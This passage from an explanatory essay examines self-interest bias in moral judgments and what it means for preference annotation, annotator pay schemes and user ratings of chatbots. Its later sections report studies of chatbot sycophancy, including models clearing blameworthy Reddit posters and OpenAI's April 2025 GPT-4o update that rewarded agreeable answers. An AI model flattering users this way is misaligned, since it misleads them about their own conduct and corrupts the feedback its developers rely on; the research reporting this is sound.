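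Observers who gained nothing gave the cheat an average moral rating of 4.34 out of 7, while those who shared the money gave her 5.70. The effect size *d*, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 0.79. This means that if you picked one observer at random from each group, the one who gained would give the higher rating about 71 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The estimate is rough because only 55 people saw the cheating. The 95 percent confidence interval for *d* runs from 0.21 to 1.31, or from about 56 to 82 times in 100.

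Observers who profited from the cheating still disapproved of it, but the prospect of a few dollars roughly halved how much they marked the cheat down. They rated her about 1.1 points lower than an honest participant, whereas observers with nothing to gain rated her about 2.3 points lower.

The researchers then tested whether people believed their own judgments. Each observer could give the other participant up to 10 złoty (about $3) of their own money. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the other participant decided how much to give back. Observers who had profited from her cheating gave 7.54 złoty on average, and those who hadn't profited gave 5.52. Bocian and colleagues infer that people sincerely believed their lenient judgments, and the transfers do show that they weren't merely being polite on a questionnaire. But the observers may have been returning a favor, or have expected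 that someone who had just earned them money would do it again, without considering her honest.

Liking seems to explain much of the effect. In the three experiments from 2014, people liked a wrongdoer more when they themselves gained from the wrong. This greater liking statistically accounted for their leniency, while changes in their mood did not. The bias disappeared when Bocian and Wojciszke gave people a reason to dislike the wrongdoer beforehand.

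Since then, larger studies have looked for circumstances that weaken the bias. In *Hypocrisy moderates self-interest bias in moral character judgments* (2024), Bocian, Myślińska-Szarek and Miazek studied judgments of wrongdoers who were also hypocrites, in four studies with 194, 193, 713 and 634 participants. Whether participants or their group benefited still affected how they judged hypocrites, but less than it affected how they judged other wrongdoers.

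Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, tested whether the bias grows when people are rushed or distracted by a second task. They expected it to, on the theory that people start from a selfish first impression and need mental effort to correct it. The bias appeared reliably across six preregistered studies with 1,680 people, but limiting time or attention had no consistent effect on its size.

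This differs from Valdesolo and DeSteno's result, where people stopped being lenient towards themselves when their minds were busy. This may be because people need effort to excuse their own conduct but not to like someone who has just brought them money. None of these studies compared the two kinds of judgment directly. Miazek and Bocian suspect that people can correct the bias only if they notice it or see it as inappropriate, but their experiments varied time and attention and did not vary awareness. Giving annotators more time for each comparison probably won't remove self-interest bias by itself.

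People also differ in how strongly they show this bias. Bocian and Miazek (2026), in *Individual differences in the self-interest bias in moral and justice judgments*, asked 1,473 people across three preregistered experiments to judge an unfair decision about money that benefited either them or someone else. The bias was stronger among greedy people and weaker among those who cared more about others' interests. Surprisingly, people who scored high on "Moral Self", one of two measures of moral identity, showed more bias. *似德非德,何以育德?*, a Chinese study of moral identity, found a similar pattern in how people judge their own conduct. Everyone accepted their own misdeeds more readily than other people's, but the gap was wider among those for whom being moral was a larger part of their identity. Asking applicants how much they care about being moral is therefore a poor way to screen them for this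 bias.

### Finding a principle, or someone else to blame

People can justify a self-serving verdict to themselves by choosing a principle that supports it, which ratings of the verdict alone don't show. *Moral Tribalism* cites Uhlmann, Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Ditto (2009), who found that people endorse general principles such as "do not kill" selectively, when these lead to conclusions that suit their politics. It also cites DeScioli and colleagues (2014), who studied rules for dividing things equally or in proportion to what each person deserves. People preferred whichever rule benefited them and judged it more moral and fair.

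The Overcoming Bias post *hypocrisy in the lab* quotes an experiment in which people said which divisions were fair in three scenarios, played games in which they made such divisions, and then answered the fairness questions again, all in one session. Their principles shifted to fit their role in the game and the choices they had made. Most of the shift came from players who had behaved more selfishly and had more bargaining power, and weaker players tended to go along with it.

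A landlord might stress the duty to keep contracts when a tenant wants to withhold rent, but stress the need for flexibility when an owner wants to end a lease early.

People can also avoid learning an inconvenient fact. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had people choose between payments without knowing how their choice would affect a partner, though they could find out for free. Many didn't look, and then took the option that paid them more. The researchers called the room for such excuses "moral wiggle room".

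People can also shift blame onto an AI system. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, ran three preregistered studies with 1,259 people on cases where a person and an AI system cause harm together. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving car to an "assertive" mode, and that the car had then hit a pedestrian. They judged themselves less harshly than Alex (−32.6 against −36.0, on a scale from −50, meaning very bad or a lot of blame, to 50). They also credited the car with slightly more agency when they had set the mode themselves (3.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale).

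The difference in blame is small but relevant to user feedback. Someone who took a chatbot's advice, treated a friend badly and now regrets it may click thumbs-down partly to shift some of the blame to the chatbot. The developer would then record a complaint about the advice even if it was reasonable.

### From the laboratory to annotation

The table lists differences that researchers reported in enough detail to compare, along with two null results. The values of *d* for the library and the self-driving car come from the published averages and spreads.

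| Experiment | People compared | What was at stake | Difference in judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library fine, Bocian and Wojciszke | 40 | A real fine, waived or collected | 6.22 against 5.30 out of 7 (*d* about 1.0) |
| Cheating on sums, Bocian and colleagues | 55 | A real share of the money | 5.70 against 4.34 out of 7 (*d* = 0.79) |
| Everyday misdeeds, Sun and colleagues | 50 | Imagined blame for oneself or another | 0.50 points (*d* about 0.5) |
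| Self-driving car, Dong and Bocian | 391 | Imagined blame for oneself or another | 3.4 points out of 100 (*d* about 0.17) |
| Arbitrary groups, Robertson and colleagues | 610 | The good name of a new group | No general favoritism |
| Four short stories, Bocian and Wojciszke | 64 | An imagined promotion, flat or place on a course | No difference between own and others' interests |

The effects are largest in the experiments where the gain was real, but those experiments were also small. Small experiments give unstable results, and the published ones tend to overstate effects. The other two experiments in Bocian and Wojciszke's original paper, with 40 people each, found correlations of 0.39 and 0.26 between having a stake and judging leniently. With so few people, an observed correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true value from just below zero to about 0.53.

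The evidence for the direction of self-interest bias is stronger than the evidence for its size. The bias appeared in the same direction again in the 2016 experiment and in the three papers from 2024 to 2026, which had nearly 4,900 participants in total. However, Konrad Bocian is an author of all this work, so a replication by an unconnected team would add considerably to the evidence. Several laboratories have found that people judge themselves leniently, but this effect varies more with the task. The claim that people excuse anyone who slightly resembles them deserves little weight.

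An annotator's situation also differs from these experiments. In the library and webcam experiments, the judge gained money directly from the actions of the person being judged, and came to like her for it. An annotator who is a landlord gains nothing from telling another landlord's tenant to keep paying rent, and has no reason to like her. If his interests influence his verdict, they probably do so through the principles he favors, and there is less evidence here for that kind of influence.

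The form of the judgment also matters. Participants in the laboratory rated one person on a scale, while annotators usually choose between two answers. The observers who profited still rated the cheat below an honest participant, so most of them would presumably have picked the honest one if asked to choose between them. A stake of that size should change few choices when one answer is clearly better, and more when the two are close. Moral comparisons are often close, but these experiments did not measure how many choices would change.

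The sums were small, usually a few dollars, and it isn't clear how larger ones would affect people's judgments. A landlord with $900 a month at risk has a stronger motive to judge in his own favor than a student with a library fine, but he may also be more aware of that motive and more careful to look impartial.

Finally, annotators read conversations as written stories about strangers, much like the stories in the last row of the table. In that study, 64 students read about promotions and other benefits that went to people who did or didn't deserve them. Half the students imagined that their own interests were involved, but this didn't change the pattern of their judgments. The result is mildly reassuring about annotators who have no real interest in a case, but less so about the landlord, who has real rent at stake. It also means that a developer can't find out how a stake affects the landlord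 by asking other people to imagine that they own two apartments.

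## What paid annotators stand to gain, and what payment can fix

Annotators judge strangers' cases, so most of what they can gain comes from the job rather than from the moral verdict. They can finish sooner, get their work accepted and stay eligible for the next project. Some may also see a chance to help their political or social side.

Wanting to finish sooner and get paid can change an annotator's moral verdict if one answer takes less work to choose or looks safer to submit, even though these motives have nothing to do with who was right in the conversation. Everyone on the project then has the same incentive to choose that answer, which biases the verdicts in one direction instead of only adding noise.

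### Saving effort

Stephanie Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* summarizes more than a decade of her research on people who give wrong answers to get through a survey faster. They typically do this on filter questions, such as whether a household bought any clothes, where a "yes" leads to more questions about each purchase. When the extra questions follow immediately, people learn to say "no". Eckman and her colleagues checked survey answers against administrative records and found strong evidence of this. She also estimated that households underreport their purchases by about 5 percentage points in the first round of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. People who stayed in that survey for four rounds tended to give better answers over time, so practice doesn't necessarily make misreporting worse.

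An annotation form can create the same temptation. If annotators must write an explanation only when they mark an answer as harmful, marking it harmless is quicker.

The design of an annotation form can affect how people label hate speech. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and others. Annotators marked 41.3 percent of tweets as hate speech when the same screen also asked about offensive language. When the questions were on separate screens, they marked 46.6 percent if the hate speech question came first and 39.3 percent if it came second.

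Kern and colleagues then tested whether such differences affect the models trained on the labels. They randomly assigned 917 American annotators to one of five layouts and collected three judgments of each of 3,000 tweets under every layout. The tweets, definitions and hourly pay were the same in all five.

| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
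| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single-screen layout takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common in practice. It also produced the fewest labels of each kind. In the last two layouts, annotators used each label less often when it came in the second batch, after they had already labeled up to 50 tweets.

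Annotators saving effort would explain both patterns, but the experiment can't separate this from other causes. On the single screen, some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, while others may have thought they had to pick whichever label fitted better. The researchers suspect that fatigue affected the second batches but did not test this.

The researchers trained copies of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that people had marked as offensive and its accuracy on the rest. Tested on labels pooled from all five layouts, the models trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2 percent, while the others scored 79.2 to 80.2 percent. The loss is small, but nobody knows which layout gave the right labels, so a developer who had used only one would have had no reason to suspect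 a problem.

Annotators now often check an AI system's suggestions instead of labeling from scratch, and the effort of correcting a suggestion can also affect their decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check ten emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half.

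Their accuracy didn't suffer, because they accepted more correct suggestions as well as more wrong ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice that the extra box had made people agree with the AI system more often. The developer couldn't measure accuracy on a moral question with no agreed answer, but the extra work could still push annotators towards agreeing.

Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than the extra typing. Those who viewed AI favorably let more errors through, even though they could look up the correct value of every figure.

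Two studies from late 2026 concern judgments closer to moral ones. For *WarBias* (2026), a collection of stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by war, reviewers swiped to accept or reject test items. Six of them completed 40 or more reviews, and all six rejected fewer items after their twentieth review than before it. If each reviewer had been equally likely to reject more or fewer, all six would have rejected fewer about 1 time in 64. But six people is a very small sample, and they may have become used to the material rather than tired of it. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) found that inviting annotators to discuss their own experiences before labeling shifted their judgments of harm and made those judgments more varied. It warns that someone could use a tool that does this to manufacture the labels they want.

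### Getting the work accepted

Annotators also have a reason to guess what the client wants. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of people who label images, found that when annotators had to make sense of the data themselves, they mainly asked "what would the client want?" rather than what the image contained.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and describes the same behavior among workers in poorer countries. Under threat of non-payment, these workers suppress their own cultural views and try to guess the requester's. The review cites three studies for this and doesn't estimate how common it is, but a worker who loses a day's pay when a client rejects her labels has little reason to defend an unusual moral view.

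This incentive can lead an annotator with no stake in a question to answer in the client's interest. Suppose an annotator who owns no property thinks the tenant without heating should be told that she may withhold rent. But the annotator suspects that the company fears blame for evictions, so she picks the answer that tells the tenant to keep paying. If enough annotators do this, the company may believe that independent people share its caution.

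Developers differ in how much they encourage such guessing. OpenAI preferred annotators who agreed with its researchers when it built InstructGPT. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement in its 2022 research and banned only a few whose data were very poor. For the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries received hourly rates set in advance, from $28 to $90 depending on country and education. They were told to follow their own opinions rather than a set of criteria. An hourly rate removes the reward for rushing, but annotators who want more work may still wonder what would please the client.

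A worker's approval record is not reliable evidence of careful work. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), researchers hired people to label political posts and required an approval rate of at least 98 percent over at least 1,000 earlier tasks. Several of the busiest workers still labeled posts without reading them. The researchers explain that many clients are reluctant to reject bad work because workers can retaliate with bad reviews on sites where they rate clients.

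### Clear rules and a bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared higher pay with clearer instructions as ways to get more careful judgments. They asked 307 people to decide whether each of 100 photographed building entrances was barrier-free. One group saw only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. A second saw incomplete rules, and a third saw detailed rules that ruled out steps, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimeters and required a handrail on every ramp. Half the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

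Participants with detailed rules were right 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for those with incomplete rules and 74.9 percent for those with the standard. The bonus led people to spend longer on each image, 3.14 seconds instead of 2.47, but it raised accuracy only from 78.2 to 80.1 percent, and that gain was statistically clear only among people with detailed rules. So people tried harder for the bonus, but this helped little when they didn't know what to look for.

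Detailed rules did better in the comparison partly because the correct answers were labels that one of the researchers had assigned using those rules. A participant with only the general standard could lose marks for accepting a ramp without a handrail, even if she had good reason to think a wheelchair user could manage it. The detailed rules helped participants agree with the people who wrote them. A developer that wants annotators to apply its own policy should want this agreement, but it can't treat it as evidence that the policy is fair.

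In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half the participants £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10 percent. The offer had no consistent effect. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, or that participants were already doing their best.

### Loyalty to a side

An annotator may want to help her own side even when nobody pays her to. This motive is easy to overestimate, because people on different sides often disagree honestly about what a platform or chatbot should allow.

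In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tried to separate loyalty from honest disagreement. They showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans false headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Each person saw one headline that suited their own party and one that suited the other. Democrats wanted the platform to remove a headline 69 percent of the time, and Republicans 34 percent.

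Republicans were equally willing to remove false headlines that helped either party, which is not what we would expect if party loyalty explained this gap. Democrats wanted to remove 75 percent of the headlines that suited Republicans and 64 percent of those that suited Democrats.

Part of those 11 points reflects what participants believed rather than loyalty. Despite the warning, they rated about 20 percent of the headlines as accurate, and they more readily believed headlines that suited them. Appel and colleagues estimate that such beliefs account for about 62 percent of the Democrats' favoritism, which leaves roughly 4 points for everything else. Among people who agreed that a headline was inaccurate, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* also found that partisan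 differences remained among people with accurate beliefs.

Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, found even less favoritism. They showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of hateful posts and randomly varied the target, the severity and the poster's party. The poster's party did not affect whether people removed the posts. Participants from both parties removed more posts as the language got worse, but Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to remove most kinds of post.

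Deciding whether a post should stay up is a different task from rating someone's character, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that Americans judge people from the other party as less fair. Annotators may be more partisan when judging which of two people behaved badly than when judging whether an answer is acceptable.

Honest disagreement can still leave some people worse off. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analyzed 16,221 Americans' judgments of 102,463 online comments. Judging the same comments, women wanted them removed 33 percent of the time and men 30 percent. Asian participants wanted them removed 39 percent of the time, more than any other racial group in the study. Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams drawn from these people. Teams that were 10 percent men removed 22.5 percent of the toxicity that women perceived,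 while teams that were 90 percent men removed 12 percent. Chen and Lee make no claim about moderators' motives, and the result could occur without anyone being self-serving.

Paying annotators for accuracy can't settle such disagreements, because the developer would first have to decide whose standard counts as accurate. The evidence also gives little reason to dismiss Republicans' or Democrats' labels as attempts to help their party.

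### Paying for correct answers

Economists who study how to pay annotators usually use a principal-agent model. The developer (the principal) wants careful work but can't see how much effort the annotator (the agent) puts in, so it checks a sample of the answers and bases pay on the result.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator either treats a comparison carefully or flips a coin. Suppose she is careful a share *c* of the time, and that a share *p* of careful people would choose answer *a*. Her chance of choosing *a* is then:

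P(*a*) = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1/2

Suppose 80 percent of careful people prefer *a*, and an annotator is careful 60 percent of the time and chooses at random otherwise. She chooses *a* with probability 0.48 + 0.20, or 68 percent. Carelessness moves that probability towards 50 percent but never below it, so *a* still wins if there are enough annotators like her.

By contrast, the landlord with two apartments has a stake in the answers. He may read every rent question closely and still pick the answer that suits landlords. He would do very well on one check that Liu and her coauthors propose, which is whether an annotator's answers are consistent with each other.

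Even inconsistent annotators may not be answering at random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency leaned in a particular direction in two datasets of human feedback. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Filtering out careless annotators can therefore change the moral content of the data, but it doesn't show that the remaining annotators are impartial.

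The form of payment also matters. A developer can pay a fixed bonus to everyone who passes a check, or raise pay steadily with the measured quality of the work. A fixed bonus tempts annotators to do just enough to pass. In the model, the developer incurs a loss because it can't see effort directly. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with a fixed bonus and 1/*n* with steadily rising pay, where *n* is the number of answers the developer checks. Checking 100 answers instead of 25 would cut the loss to about 42 percent of its original size with a fixed bonus and to 25 percent with steadily rising pay.

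Developers often check annotators with golden questions, which have known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these should have nearly certain answers and the same format as ordinary questions. To find such questions, they picked the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident.

They then tested this with 90 annotators, who each compared nine pairs of answers for safety. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the checks were ordinary-looking golden questions. For the other 45, the same questions included an instruction such as "select Response 2".

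Annotators who passed the golden questions were right on 92.2 percent of the remaining comparisons, and those who failed were right on 81.1 percent. For the check that used visible instructions, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent. So both checks helped to identify careful people. The golden questions seemed to work better, but with so few annotators the difference may be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

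Self-interest also has little effect on an annotator's answer when the correct answer is nearly certain. One comparison in the experiment was about how to smuggle weapons past customs. The landlord would get this right and collect his bonus, but the developer would learn nothing from his answer about how he judges rent disputes.

The developer could use a rent dispute as a golden question instead, but it would have to decide the answer itself, and it would be paying annotators to agree with it. Using a reward model to select the questions wouldn't solve this, because a model trained on landlords' judgments might be most confident about the answers landlords like. Human experts can review the selected questions, as the researchers suggest, but they may also have a stake in the answers.

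### Paying for agreement with other annotators

Peer prediction needs no answer key. It scores people by how their answers correlate with those of their peers (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*). If annotators were paid for simple agreement, they could all earn the full amount by always clicking the first answer, so some versions subtract the agreement that would arise anyway.

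Suppose an annotator earns $1 if she and a partner choose the same side on the same comparison, and loses $1 if her choice on one comparison matches her partner's choice on a different one. The fairer answer appears first half the time, and a careful, impartial annotator recognizes it 80 percent of the time. Two such annotators match on the same comparison with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, and across different comparisons with probability 0.5, so each earns 18 cents on average.

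Now suppose that both annotators are landlords who choose whichever answer suits landlords. They recognize that answer 95 percent of the time, because it is easier to see who gains than who is right, but it is the fairer answer only half the time.

| Annotator | Partner | Match on the same comparison | Match across different comparisons | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Impartial | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |
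| Always clicks the first answer | Impartial | 50% | 50% | $0.00 |
| Favors landlords | Favors landlords | 90.5% | 50% | $0.405 |
| Impartial | Favors landlords | 50% | 50% | $0.00 |

The scheme works against the lazy annotator, who earns nothing. But the two landlords earn more than twice as much as the two impartial annotators. An impartial annotator among landlords earns no more than someone who doesn't read, so she has a financial incentive to learn to judge as they do.

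Under peer prediction's mathematical guarantees, an annotator does best by reporting what she actually thinks if others do the same. A landlord who sincerely believes that tenants should keep paying is reporting truthfully when he says so. Peer prediction could discourage him from knowingly misreporting, but it can't correct a judgment he has talked himself into.

The guarantees also depend on assumptions that real annotators may not meet. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models, notes that the classic result unrealistically requires everyone to start with the same expectations. It proves that this assumption isn't needed if the pool of participants is large and diverse enough. Most schemes also make honesty pay best on average, but an annotator who receives a bonus only above some score cares about her chance of reaching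 that score. Zhang and colleagues designed a scheme for two-way choices in which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any score as any other strategy.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is more favorable to minority opinions. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how others will answer, and opinions that prove more common than predicted earn more. If 40 percent choose *b* when the average prediction was 30 percent, each person who chose *b* scores ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29, and each person who chose *a* scores ln(0.60/0.70), or about −0.15. (A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.) People who sincerely hold a minority opinion can therefore earn more than the majority. But the score depends on how common an opinion is and how common people expected it to be, so a view that landlords hold out of self-interest can earn as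 much as one they would hold anyway.

Agreement among annotators can be misleading even when none of them has a stake in the verdict. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, but they present no new data. If they are right, checking for agreement would miss the shift, and paying for agreement would reward it.

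For contested moral comparisons, a developer would do better to pay by the hour and accept the work whichever answer the annotator chooses. It can still use golden questions to catch people who aren't reading, provided that landlords and tenants would answer them the same way. The form should also involve the same amount of work for either answer, so if choosing "withhold rent" requires a written reason, choosing "keep paying" should too.

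## Users who rate answers about their own conduct

A user who asks a chatbot whether she behaved badly, and then rates the answer, is judging her own case. If the chatbot tells the woman who kept her roommate's $300 to let it go, she can keep the money with a clear conscience. Developers can adjust an annotator's incentives, but not hers, because nobody pays her for the rating. Her roommate might rate the same answer very differently but never sees it. In Batson's experiments, flipping a coin helped people feel fair about taking the better task, and an approving chatbot could help her feel fair about keeping the money.

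### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots approve of what users do. They gave 11,587 messages to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and used an AI grader to record whether each answer explicitly endorsed the user's action. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

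Some of the messages were 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which readers had blamed the poster. The models cleared the poster in 51 percent of these cases. One poster had hung bags of trash on a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

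The human approval rate on these posts is zero because of how the researchers picked them, so the 51 percent measures how often the models disagreed with Reddit. Reddit's readers may be harsher than most people, but the finding held when the researchers used judgments from online crowdworkers instead. Another 6,560 messages described possibly harmful acts, such as pasting an old supervisor's signature onto new documents. A typical model clearly approved or disapproved in about 1,400 of these cases, and on average the models approved in 47 percent of those answers.

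A model might approve of the trash on the tree because its standards are more relaxed than Reddit's. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models both sides of a conflict. It used 1,591 posts in which Reddit users had cleared the poster, along with versions that GPT-4o retold from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent standards, strict or relaxed, should not clear both people. On average, the models cleared both in 48 percent of the pairs, ranging from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for a small Llama model. If both people in such a conflict clicked thumbs-up, the developer would see two satisfied users and no sign that their verdicts conflicted.

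These models are now old, and later ones vary widely. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to tempt a chatbot into agreeing when it shouldn't. Claude 4.6 Opus wrongly agreed about 0.2 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 48 percent.

### What approval does to the user and to the rating

Cheng, Lee and their coauthors then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts posted on Reddit. Readers had blamed the poster in each conflict, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants read GPT-4o's approving reply, and others read a reply in the same style that used a Reddit commenter's arguments to explain why the poster was wrong.

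In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

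The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
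| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval made people surer that they had been right and less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent apologized or admitted fault after approval, compared with 75 percent after disapproval. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of the reply but did not make it less persuasive.

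The ratings of quality, trust and reuse bear most directly on user feedback, and all of them favored the approving adviser, though the effect on any single rating was modest. The published interval for the live chats implies that a randomly chosen participant who had received approval would rate the answers higher than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 59 times in 100. Approval had a larger effect on how people judged their own conduct, for which the corresponding figure is about 67 in 100.

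Participants also did not seem to notice that the approving chatbot was taking their side. When they described the chatbots in their own words, 7 percent called the approving one objective or unbiased, compared with 8 percent for the disapproving one. People who saw their adviser as more objective were also more affected by its approval. This resembles Kunda's "illusion of objectivity", except that people attributed the objectivity to the chatbot rather than to their own reasoning.

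It is less clear that having a stake caused the higher ratings. The disapproving chatbot in the live chats condemned people whatever they had done. Some of them had presumably done nothing wrong, so their low ratings would be fair. Unfair condemnation can't be the whole explanation, because approval raised quality ratings at least as much in the imagined conflicts, where the disapproving reply matched Reddit's verdict. But participants didn't know Reddit's verdict, and the researchers had picked conflicts in which GPT-4o disagreed with it, so some participants may honestly have thought the approving reply was right.

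Of the three experiments, the gap in quality ratings was smallest in the live chats, where people discussed their own behavior. If a real stake were the main cause, one might also expect the gap to be largest there. But the conflicts and conversations differed too much between experiments to show whether a real stake was the main cause. None of the experiments tested this directly by asking people with no part in a conflict to rate the same replies.

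The experiments also had no neutral group, so the gap could come as much from disliking blame as from liking approval. Cheng and her coauthors explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. If the woman with the $300 does the same, a chatbot that avoids taking sides may get a thumbs-up from her and leave her thinking she can keep the money.

### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

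The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company also changed several other things, including how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

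OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had not told them to look for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy either. Its other evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and responded favorably. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

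An A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a model trained on some users' ratings will do well when other users rate it. The testers' view was more independent, and they may also have noticed flattery more easily because they weren't asking about their own quarrels.

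The company rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. By April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good.

The episode is limited evidence about moral judgment. OpenAI published no figures on how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, and it did not separate ratings of advice about people's conduct from ratings of recipes or computer code. It did say it had realized how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

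### What stored preferences reward

Researchers can look for the same tendency in datasets that record which answers people chose. If people reward approval, the answers they chose should be more approving than the ones they rejected.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the *ELEPHANT* study, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 personal questions. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation (reassurance and empathy) and used more hedged, indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing, such as the assumption that a coworker is simply "difficult". Most of the questions came from PRISM, a dataset in which paid participants rated answers to their own prompts. Another 99 came from a dataset in which an AI system, rather than a person, chose the preferred answers.

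The published version of *ELEPHANT*, which uses a slightly larger set of questions, reports emotional validation in 38 percent of preferred answers and 33 percent of rejected ones, and indirectness in 58 and 54 percent. Preferred answers accepted the user's framing in 18 percent of cases and rejected answers in 19 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset for which Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the more helpful answer, the figures for validation were only 5 and 4 percent.

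Validation can be appropriate, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI grader assess both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claims deserved agreement. They used three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment is the five-country dataset whose annotators followed their own opinions.

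Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| User's claims | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

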